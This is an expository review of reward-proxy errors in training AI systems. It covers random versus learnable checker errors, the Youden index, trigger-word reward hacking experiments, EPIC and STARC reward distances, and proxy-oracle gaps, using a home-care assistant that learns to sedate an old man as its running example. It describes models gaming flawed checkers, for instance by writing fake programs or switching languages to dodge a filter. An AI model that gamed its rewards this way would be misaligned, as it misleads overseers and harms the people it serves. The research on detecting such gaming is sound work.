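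The proof assumes that a report can be wrong only because of where the agent receives it. This assumption fits a faulty camera but not a mistaken belief that everybody shares. If everybody believes that a quiet old man must be contented, for example, a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgement needs different assumptions.

When richer feedback is unavailable, they suggest choosing at random among the states with high observed reward, which they call quantilising. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent picks from those that score at least 0.97. Their model assumes that good states are plentiful, so at least 3% of states qualify and at most about 3% of those are corrupt. Average regret is then no more than about 0.06. An assistant choosing among 10,000 plans could avoid most of the overrated ones this way, but it would probably miss the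 best plan.

### How much a fixed proxy would have to specify

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain about people's preferences to be safe in the hands of a highly capable system. Their objectives are "consequentialist", meaning that the reward depends only on outcomes. A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than what the best untrained policy would achieve. Their theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

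(1/p) × D bits

of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

The bound is a product because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a proxy must identify roughly a million acceptable outcomes before the system can probably reach one.

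How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, and an arbitrary objective worth about 0.001 to people, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A thumbs-up rating carries at most one bit, so this would take roughly 4 billion ratings or more, which is a lot but within reach. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total because they assume that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes.

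The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one sedated day is bad gives the designer no information about the next. A second version lets the designer generalise within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But p is the figure for the most attainable group, so if "a day much like last Tuesday" forms one group and is nearly always possible, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to D.

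Another assumption is that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, meaning that the designer fixes it without regard to what the system will be able to do. This is plainly false of the home-care assistant, whose designer can see the sedative in the medicine cabinet and penalise its use. It is also doubtful for language models, because raters usually judge outputs that a model has produced. Marklund and colleagues' claim that their results apply to any objective from a modern industrial pipeline therefore seems too strong. The assumption is more plausible for a system that invents strategies nobody has imagined, because a designer cannot tailor a proxy to them.

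Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the system acts and letting the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This requires a system that accepts correction, and they leave open when it would prevent catastrophe. They also prove that weaker optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the best untrained policy. The proof does not show how to find that combination.

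### Whether errors in welfare signals are heavy-tailed

The direct measurements come from reward models for text, not from signals of welfare. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random text with each of two open reward models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for inputs that would earn extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while greatly increasing KL divergence. This suggests light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors.

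A welfare signal such as a thumbs-up or a ten-point satisfaction rating has a maximum score, but its error can still be very large if welfare itself can fall very low. When a camera classifies a man in agony as content, the error is larger the worse his agony is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that if the goal has a long tail and the proxy does not, the proxy's largest overestimates occur at the goal's worst values. Whether a bounded rating has heavy-tailed errors may therefore depend on how bad lives can get, and how often.

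Signals that add up over time, such as hours of viewing, have no such ceiling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops between a recommender and its users could produce heavy tails. They simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has shown, and a proxy that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score achieved less than 2% of the best possible goal score. Part of this shortfall comes from their formula for satisfaction, which gives an exact match about a thousand times the value of a near miss. They present the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

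A designer could try to measure the tail directly by comparing the proxy with an oracle, an expensive but trusted measurement of welfare such as a long interview by a social worker. The designer would need about 3,000 interviews to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error that occurs once in a thousand cases. The interviews would also have to cover the kinds of day that the trained assistant might create. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a tail diagnostic for best-of-n selection and also treats the diagnostic as an audit that needs independent ground truth.

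## Random errors and errors the system can learn to produce

If each day counts as either good or bad for the old man, a detector that classifies him as content or not content can overstate the day's reward by at most one unit. It can still ruin the assistant's training if the assistant learns to cause the detector's mistakes.

### Why random errors leave the ranking intact

Suppose the true reward r is 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad one. The false-positive rate, a, is the chance that the detector pays the assistant after a bad day. The false-negative rate, b, is the chance that it pays nothing after a good day. If the errors are random, the average payment is a for a bad day and 1 − b for a good one, and one formula covers both:

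expected proxy reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r.

The quantity in brackets is the Youden index, J, which statisticians also use to rate medical tests. It is the average reward for a good day minus the average reward for a bad day, so it equals 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for an uninformative one. The a at the front adds the same amount to every plan, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If J is above zero, a plan that gives the man more good days gets more reward on average, however noisy the detector is. If J is below zero, the ranking reverses and the assistant learns to give him bad days.

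Detector A, the noisy one, errs at random 20% of the time in each direction, which gives J = 0.6. Detector B, the sedation-blind one, makes mistakes only about sedation. In the recordings of ordinary care, carers sedated someone on 1% of days, so B was right on the other 99%. Real help produces a good day nine times in ten, and sedation never does.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the recordings | 80% | 99% |
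| J on the recordings | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| Average payment for real help | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Average payment for sedation | 0.2 | 1 |

Detector A gives an average reward of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 for help and only its false-positive rate for sedation. Detector B gives a reward whenever help works and whenever the assistant sedates the man. A makes twenty times as many mistakes as B on the recordings, but it correctly ranks help above sedation, while B ranks sedation higher.

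The sign of J does not reveal this. If the assistant sedated the man on half of all days, B's J would fall to 0.09, and at nine days in ten it would be 0.01, but it would stay above zero until sedation was permanent. J averages over all bad days, and B still correctly marks the few on which real help failed, which keeps the average positive. A positive J therefore guarantees the right direction only if the error rates are the same for every plan.

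Random errors also do harm, because they slow learning. Suppose the assistant compares two routines, one that gives good days 90% of the time and one that gives them 80% of the time. With a perfect detector, it needs about 100 days of each before the difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Detector A shrinks the difference from 0.10 to 0.06 and adds scatter, so the comparison takes about 460 days of each. The old man would therefore spend more than a year on the worse routine, unless assistants in many homes pooled their results.

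The formula also allows for only two kinds of day, good and bad. Suppose one plan gives the man 90% good days and 10% days of agony, while another gives him 85% good days and 15% days of mild boredom. Detector A gives an average reward of 0.74 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so it ranks the plan with agony higher. A perfect two-valued detector would do the same, because J measures only how well a signal separates good days from bad ones, not how bad the bad ones are.

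### Corrupting the reward on purpose

To test the formula, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can corrupt the reward and still measure the system's true performance. Mathematics and programming offer such tasks, and developers already train language models on them, using a program to check each answer. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

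Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect this method. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at a rate of roughly

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive while the model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the sign of J decides whether the wrong ones die out or take over. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which is the distinction in the paper's title. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. The formula also implies that a model which never gets a question right learns nothing about it, since there is no correct answer to reinforce.

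They tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran tests on each answer, then randomly flipped the pass-or-fail verdict with chosen probabilities. The results below are averages of five runs, measured on problems kept out of training. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
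|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The prediction about direction is well supported. A checker that was only slightly misleading destroyed almost all of the model's ability. However, answers over the length limit also scored zero, which may have made the real J even lower.

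The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues do not claim to know whether they would have caught up. The runs also had no penalty for departing from the reference policy. In their theory, that penalty makes the model settle somewhere between the reference policy and perfect performance, at a point that depends on J, so noise also lowers the final result. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though another unusual setting may explain part of the loss.

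With J fixed at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their theory, but the result they cite is about the last stage of training, and it favours a checker without false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. Their equation explains the finding better when applied to the start of training. When only 12.8% of the answers are right, most answers could produce a false positive, and the extra scatter makes σ larger. The equation then predicts that learning begins about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. This advantage disappears when the model gets half its answers right, and reverses after that. An assistant that already gives the old man good days most of the time would be past that point, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer random false negatives in its case.

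Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, also found that neither kind of error was consistently worse. They trained two models to do long sums, using a checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers (false positives) or randomly rejected half of all right ones (false negatives). Qwen3-1.7B finished at 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives, but OLMo3-7B finished at 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives.

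In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also tested unequal error rates, and they warn against concluding from the results that one error is preferable. For each group of answers, their program decided at random whether to reject all the right answers and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. If it did neither, right answers still scored higher than wrong ones. If it did both, wrong answers scored higher. If it did only one, every answer got the same reward and there was nothing to learn. With rates of 30% and 10%, these outcomes have probabilities of 63%, 3% and 34%, and the first minus the second is 0.60, which is J again. The probabilities are the same whichever error has which rate, so swapping the rates changes essentially nothing, and the test could not have shown which error is worse. The study does not support advising designers to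 put precision first, meaning few false positives among the accepted answers, although Gupta and Joshi cite it as giving that advice.

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues kept the two rates equal and trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. When they flipped every verdict in 20% of the groups, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without errors. At 30%, it stayed within about two points. The test had only 90 problems, so these results are quite uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

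Even when errors were random, their effect depended on how they were distributed as well as on their rate. Flipping every verdict in 10% of groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered it to 86.4%. Individual flips may do more damage because they change an answer's rank within its group. The figure for individual answers comes from just two runs.

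Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although at a J of 0.4 it should at worst have learned slowly. Tolerance for random errors evidently depends on the model as well as on J.

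Success with Qwen models is also hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, made small and erratic gains with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones, much as J predicts.

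Lv and colleagues used the general version of that model, so the doubt applies less directly to their result. The doubt still matters for the field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. A designer building the assistant on any other model has little evidence about how much random error it would tolerate.

### Triggers the system can learn

Random errors do not reward any particular habit. To study errors that do, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and changed the checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word. With a correct checker, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy and OLMo3-7B reached 93.5%. When the chosen word was "python", they ended at 0.6% and 2.0%. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random had lowered their accuracy by only 3.4 and 6.1 points, respectively.

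The results depended heavily on which word the checker accepted. When it accepted anything containing "Certainly", Qwen still reached 64.3% and OLMo 54.3%. In the examples that Egashira and colleagues examined, a model trained on "Certainly" opened its answer with the word and then did the sum properly, while a model trained on "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. In both cases the trigger soon appeared in nearly every answer, so nearly every answer earned the full reward and training had few differences in reward to learn from. This stopped the improvement partway with "Certainly", but the models trained on "python" had by then lost the ability they started with.

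To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are, measured by the true reward. They tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Phrases that were common before training and were associated with worse answers tended to cause collapse, while phrases associated with better answers tended to stop progress early.

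How often the untrained model already used a trigger phrase strongly affected the outcome. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same slightly negative conditional advantage. The first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and training on it ended at 2% because the model began repeating its instructions instead of answering. The second appeared in 5.9%, and training ended at 89% because the model stopped using the phrase before it became established. A different model, which never wrote "python" before training, learned normally with that trigger.

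A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. When it earned the reward 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly, and Qwen began to collapse before recovering. Gupta and Joshi say the 50% trigger was harmless because its conditional advantage was low. That cannot be the whole reason, because conditional advantage comes from the true rewards and does not change with how often the trigger works.

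If detector B misread sedation only with probability q, sedation would earn an average reward of q and real help would earn 0.9, so the assistant would earn more by helping whenever q was below 0.9. If the man were so ill that help worked on only four days in ten, sedation would earn more even with a q of 0.5. The same detector could therefore be safe or unsafe depending on how hard the patient is to help.

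The arithmetic models began at about 20% accuracy, so using a trigger that was rewarded half the time at first brought more reward on average than an honest attempt. Presumably, learning to add faster than they learned to write fake programs protected them. An assistant that improves slowly at caring for people might not have that protection.

The checker's error rate before training did not predict the damage well. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on either side of the correct answer, the models stopped improving early. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of accepted wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because one-sided errors push a model steadily in one direction. A detector that accepts both slight fussing and slight neglect might likewise do less harm than one that accepts only slight fussing, because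 the second would reward the assistant for fussing more and more.

Learnable false negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detection program misidentified. After a delay, both got better at arithmetic. These workarounds did no harm there because only the final number mattered. But an assistant that began speaking Chinese to a man who understands only English would avoid the false negative and leave him unable to understand the answer. So the finding that false negatives merely delay learning applies to welfare only if the behaviour that avoids them doesn't harm the person.

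The same pattern appeared in three repetitions of the main runs and in a test on a larger model. But Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers by hand, so the experiments show the effects of such errors and don't show how common they are.

Judges in use have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi review work on language-model judges that approve answers with no useful content. Models in training sometimes discover such flaws unaided, and five runs in one set of ten mathematics runs collapsed because of this. Models may also take a long time to find a flaw, or never find it. In another study, researchers gave judges eight biases, and the models in training took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two.

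Plesner and colleagues may have seen a model learn to exploit a judge's errors without the experiment being designed to produce this. When a small language model replaced the tests as judge, its scores kept rising while the trained model's real performance peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a larger judge, the peak was 87.1%. They ran each judge only once and could not tell whether the model had exploited the small judge or had just learned from its random errors. The same uncertainty applies to the weak medical judge described earlier.

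### Errors that persist without spreading

A false positive can recur reliably and still give the system nothing general to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined the tests supplied with the MBPP problems. Each problem has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 of the problems, using the original tests in five runs and a separate set of about a hundred tests per problem in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang had registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

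The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made no measurable difference to performance on problems kept out of training. The models improved with either set of tests, and those trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. Zhang put the upper bound on that gap at 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss set in advance as acceptable. An audit of all 2,821 false rewards found that about 48% went to programs with real bugs, while most of the others reflected disagreements between the two sets of tests.

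The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. That would explain the contrast with "python", since a bug that the tests miss on one problem earns no reward on the next. If the detector mistakes the old man's politeness about sprouts for pleasure, but only at Christmas, the assistant will keep serving him sprouts every Christmas but won't learn anything that earns false rewards during the rest of the year.

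Zhang could also predict which problems would produce the most false rewards during training. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. Two other model families gave broadly similar results. However, all three models were very small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the training was short. A more capable system might find a trick that works across many problems, and we can't tell from this experiment how soon that would happen.

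Errors can also degrade a system that cannot trigger them, if they coincide with its own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, tested an answer key in which the model's own wrong answers replaced correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss over five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. The model trained on the entirely wrong key also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each could make several attempts.

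This is less dramatic than the collapse with "python", but it suggests that designers should be careful about where labels come from. If a designer trained the contentment detector on labels written by the same language model that runs the assistant, the detector would tend to reward the assistant's misjudgements. If both wrongly classified silence as contentment, the assistant would never lose a reward for leaving the man alone.

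Gupta and Joshi conclude from such comparisons that an error's structure matters more than its rate. The structure largely determines whether learning slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate affects how much harm a given kind of error does. The studies they survey used different models and measures, so Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects and do not pool their sizes.

Designers have no correct answers about welfare to check a detector against, so they can't count on knowing which kind of error it makes. It seems unwise to assume that errors in user ratings are random. Many people like flattery, their liking for it lasts from one day to the next, and a chatbot can flatter a user in almost any conversation. As a trigger, flattery is therefore much more like "python" than like a bug that passes the tests for a single problem.

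## Measuring how far a proxy has come apart from welfare

A designer can check whether users' ratings have begun to reward flattery by comparing them with cases that somebody has already labelled, which may take an afternoon, or by following users to see how they fare, which takes months. The quicker checks come before training, so they test the proxy on behaviour that training is about to change.

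### Labelled cases and correlations

Designers usually test a proxy by its accuracy, which is how often it agrees with human labels on a set of cases. For reward models, each case is normally a pair of answers, and accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Designers can also compute the correlation between the proxy and the labels under the reference policy.

Both figures can identify a proxy that is useless or reversed from the start, but neither would have revealed the problem with the sedation-blind detector. In the recordings of ordinary care, where carers sedated someone on 1% of days, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.95 with the truth, compared with 0.42 for the noisy detector. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that every test set has this limit, because optimising a reward necessarily changes the data the reward is applied to.

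The designer could instead train a system on the proxy and watch what it does. This takes more resources, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the results can mislead. The system may behave badly only because training failed, or behave well only because of the circumstances it was tested in. Suppose the old man is best off when his daughter visits, next best off with the radio, and worst off sedated, but the detector ranks the visit first, sedation second and the radio third. The trained assistant will arrange visits, and nobody will notice the error until the daughter goes on holiday and the assistant chooses sedation over the radio.

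### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training anything. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because the size of the difference doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward creates a large difference but leaves the ranking unchanged, while two reward functions with values very close to zero differ little but can rank all policies in opposite orders. Adding a bonus when the system enters a state and subtracting it when the system leaves also changes many individual rewards but not the best policy.

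Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes such bonuses. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and converts it to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

The distance is 0 when the rewards agree perfectly and 1 when they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a system which optimises the proxy perfectly loses at most

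16 × K × D × R/(1 − γ)

of true reward, where R is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the weight of each step relative to the step before. K is the largest factor by which optimised behaviour makes any situation more common than it was in the test.

K is the weak point of this guarantee. If sedation occurs on 1% of the recorded days and on every day after training, K is at least 100. Guaranteeing a loss of less than a tenth of R/(1 − γ), which is roughly the total reward available over time, would then require D to be below about 0.00006, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.99999999. If the recordings contained no sedation, the theorem would provide no guarantee.

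Gleave and colleagues showed the consequence in a simulated maze, where the system had to travel round a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage to defeat their own measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward on random movement, an expert's movement and a mixture of the two, and did the same for a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts.

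| Reward used in training | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On expert movement, Mirage measured as close to the true reward as the true reward did to itself. Even on random movement, it measured closer than the learned reward, which went on to train a good policy. A designer who chose the proxy with the smallest distance would have chosen the worst one. Mirage's flaw showed up on the mixture because some of the attempts got round the wall and then strayed from the expert's path. The equivalent for the home-care assistant would be recordings in which carers gave sedatives freely, but a designer would look for those only if they already suspected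 that sedatives were a problem.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC does not limit the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is usually what matters. In a home where the assistant's actions make little difference, a small absolute loss might be most of the possible gain. They propose a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which also ignore differences that average out over what happens next, and which rescale both rewards before comparing them. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

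On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when the true distance was 0, although the estimates still put five rewards in a sensible order.

Neither distance can be computed for welfare, because both require the true reward for every situation in the comparison. They are more useful for testing reward-learning methods in simulations, where researchers write the true reward themselves.

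### Accurate proxies that train systems badly

A proxy can rank everything correctly and still be a poor choice. A detector might score the old man's ordinary days between 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order, and use the rest of its scale for days that the assistant never produces. The assistant would then have almost nothing to learn from, because a good day would earn barely more reward than a bad one.

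Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn from the system. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold cut in variance therefore raises that limit tenfold, however accurate the proxy is.

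To test this, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on each of six reward models, with another reward model serving as the true reward. Five of the six were trained on that model's preferences and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The sixth was the true reward with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but its scores had the lowest variance. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first two passes through the training questions, training on one imperfect proxy raised the true reward more than training on the unsqueezed true reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

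After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on answers from other sources correlated at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only six reward models and Razin and colleagues had built one to be accurate and slow. They note that the relationship varies with the models compared.

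A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers are in the test. The reward model trained only on answers from other sources ranked 76% of those correctly but only 59% of the language model's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern train systems badly and tend to cause reward hacking, so a designer should at least test the detector on days that the assistant itself has arranged. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a designer cannot choose one from a public ranking alone.

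These results apply to a system that learns in small steps. If the assistant only generates several plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, the spacing between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate proxy is always best.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by their effect on the true reward during training. In the simplest version of its model, the pressure on an output is its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the system's average reward, so training pushes down outputs that score below the average.

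An error is harmless if the mistaken score is still below average. If the detector wrongly rates a day alone in a cold kitchen above a day alone in bed, and the assistant's usual day scores higher than both, the assistant will learn to avoid both.

An error can help if it steers the system away from something mediocre. Suppose an outing with his daughter is worth 1 to the old man, a day of television 0.8 and a day of neglect −1, as in Shang and colleagues' simulations. At first the assistant arranges outings on 1% of days and television on 30%, and neglects him on the rest, so the average is −0.44. The pressure towards each activity is its share of days multiplied by how far its value exceeds that average. This is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for outings and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for television. Television soon fills nearly every day, and the assistant has hardly any outings left to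 learn from.

If the detector wrongly scores television at −1, only outings are above average and the assistant moves straight to them. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best option is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that learning about one option teaches the system nothing about the others. But an outing and a television day might both teach the assistant that the man likes company, and then going through television first could do less harm. But the error also teaches the assistant that television is as bad as neglect, so it has no reason to turn the television on when the daughter is busy.

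Shang and colleagues also count an error as harmless if the system rarely produces the output it affects. This holds only for a limited amount of training, and the output has to be rarer the longer training lasts. Random movement seldom reached the mirage in the maze, but training still produced a policy that did very badly.

They used their categories to adjust the accuracy score, forgiving a wrong ranking when every answer that should have lost also scored below average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, which is too weak to justify choosing a proxy on this score alone.

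### Signal strength and alignment

A proxy has to separate the available actions clearly, and it has to separate them in the right direction. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact formula that combines these requirements for one common method of training. In this method, the developer collects many attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the system to imitate them. If a proxy decides what counts as success, the gain in true reward at a given decision, divided by the gain from using the true reward, is

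(proxy's signal strength ÷ true reward's signal strength) × alignment.

Signal strength is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their average. Alignment is the correlation between the actions' true and proxy success rates. Both measures weight each action by how likely the system currently is to choose it, and hold the system's later behaviour fixed.

We can apply the formula to the two detectors. As before, the assistant sedates the man on 1% of days and helps him on the rest, and help produces a good day nine times in ten. With only two actions, alignment is either 1 or −1. The noisy detector has 73% of the true reward's signal strength and an alignment of 1, so a round of imitation achieves 73% of the possible gain. The sedation-blind detector has 11% of the signal strength and an alignment of −1, so a round of imitation lowers the share of good days, but only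 by 0.1 percentage points.

A proxy can also be a better training signal than the true reward if it separates actions more sharply. In Russo's example, 99 options each have an average outcome of 0.5, usually landing close to 0 or 1, while the remaining option averages 0.9 with little variation. If success means an outcome above 0.8, the good option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%, a wider gap than the one between their average outcomes. If the threshold is 0.99, the good option succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical other option 6%, so training favours the erratic options. Similarly, a designer who counted only the old man's very best days might end up with an assistant that takes risks with his medicines.

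### The gap between proxy and oracle

The sedation-blind detector does very little harm in one round, but the harm accumulates. Each round of imitation multiplies the odds of sedation by 1/0.9, because the detector passes every sedated day but only nine in ten days of real help.

| Rounds of imitation | Days with sedation | Days the detector calls content | Good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
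| 20 | 7.7% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 94.1% | 53.5% |
| 60 | 84.9% | 98.5% | 13.6% |

The detector's own figures show only slow progress. To see the damage, the designer needs to assess a sample of the days the assistant has arranged with an oracle, such as the social worker's interview, and plot the results beside the proxy's. A gap that widens as optimisation pressure increases is a sign of danger. The size of the gap is a poor guide by itself, since the noisy detector understates the share of good days by about 16 points both before and after training and does no harm.

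Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton popularised such plots in 2022. They trained language models to score well on proxy reward models, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The proxy score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

Later work found that proxies other than learned reward models can also diverge from the true reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a fixed program for checking logic puzzles whose scores began to drift away from the true ones after about 250 training steps. A gap between proxy and true scores can also be harmless, as with Zhang's leaky programming tests. Razin and colleagues found that how fast the true reward rises depends on the proxy's variance as well as its accuracy, so we can't expect a single curve for all proxies.

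The proxy itself can also become less accurate during training. Some developers who lack an answer key reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In one such run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An error rate measured only before training therefore goes out of date.

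Even when an oracle is accurate, its average score can hide harm. When researchers tracked individual problems in training of this kind, three models between them lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose. Presumably they solved the remaining problems more consistently. Similarly, a company with assistants in a thousand homes could report a stable average while some of its customers were doing much worse.

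### Random rewards as a control

A rising oracle score does not prove that the system learned anything from the proxy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose even when it was trained on random rewards, and researchers still dispute why. Some suspect that its training data already included the test. Others argue that clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the model, may have strengthened its existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. A third group found similar gains in models from other families, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal and that the model's initial strength matters instead.

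In the original study, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on a newer competition test. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, the designer should train one copy of the system on random rewards and credit the proxy only with improvement beyond that copy's. A control is even more important in a care home, where residents may cheer up because spring has come or because somebody is visiting to ask how they are.

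Gupta and Joshi list this control among the things they think every study should report. They wrote the list for tasks with checkable answers, but most of it can be adapted.

| What to report | For the home-care assistant |
|---|---|
| Both error rates, or J (the Youden index) with a margin of error, on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training | Interviews about days the assistant arranged, early and late |
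| Attempts to fool a checker that is itself a model | Actors who feign contentment |
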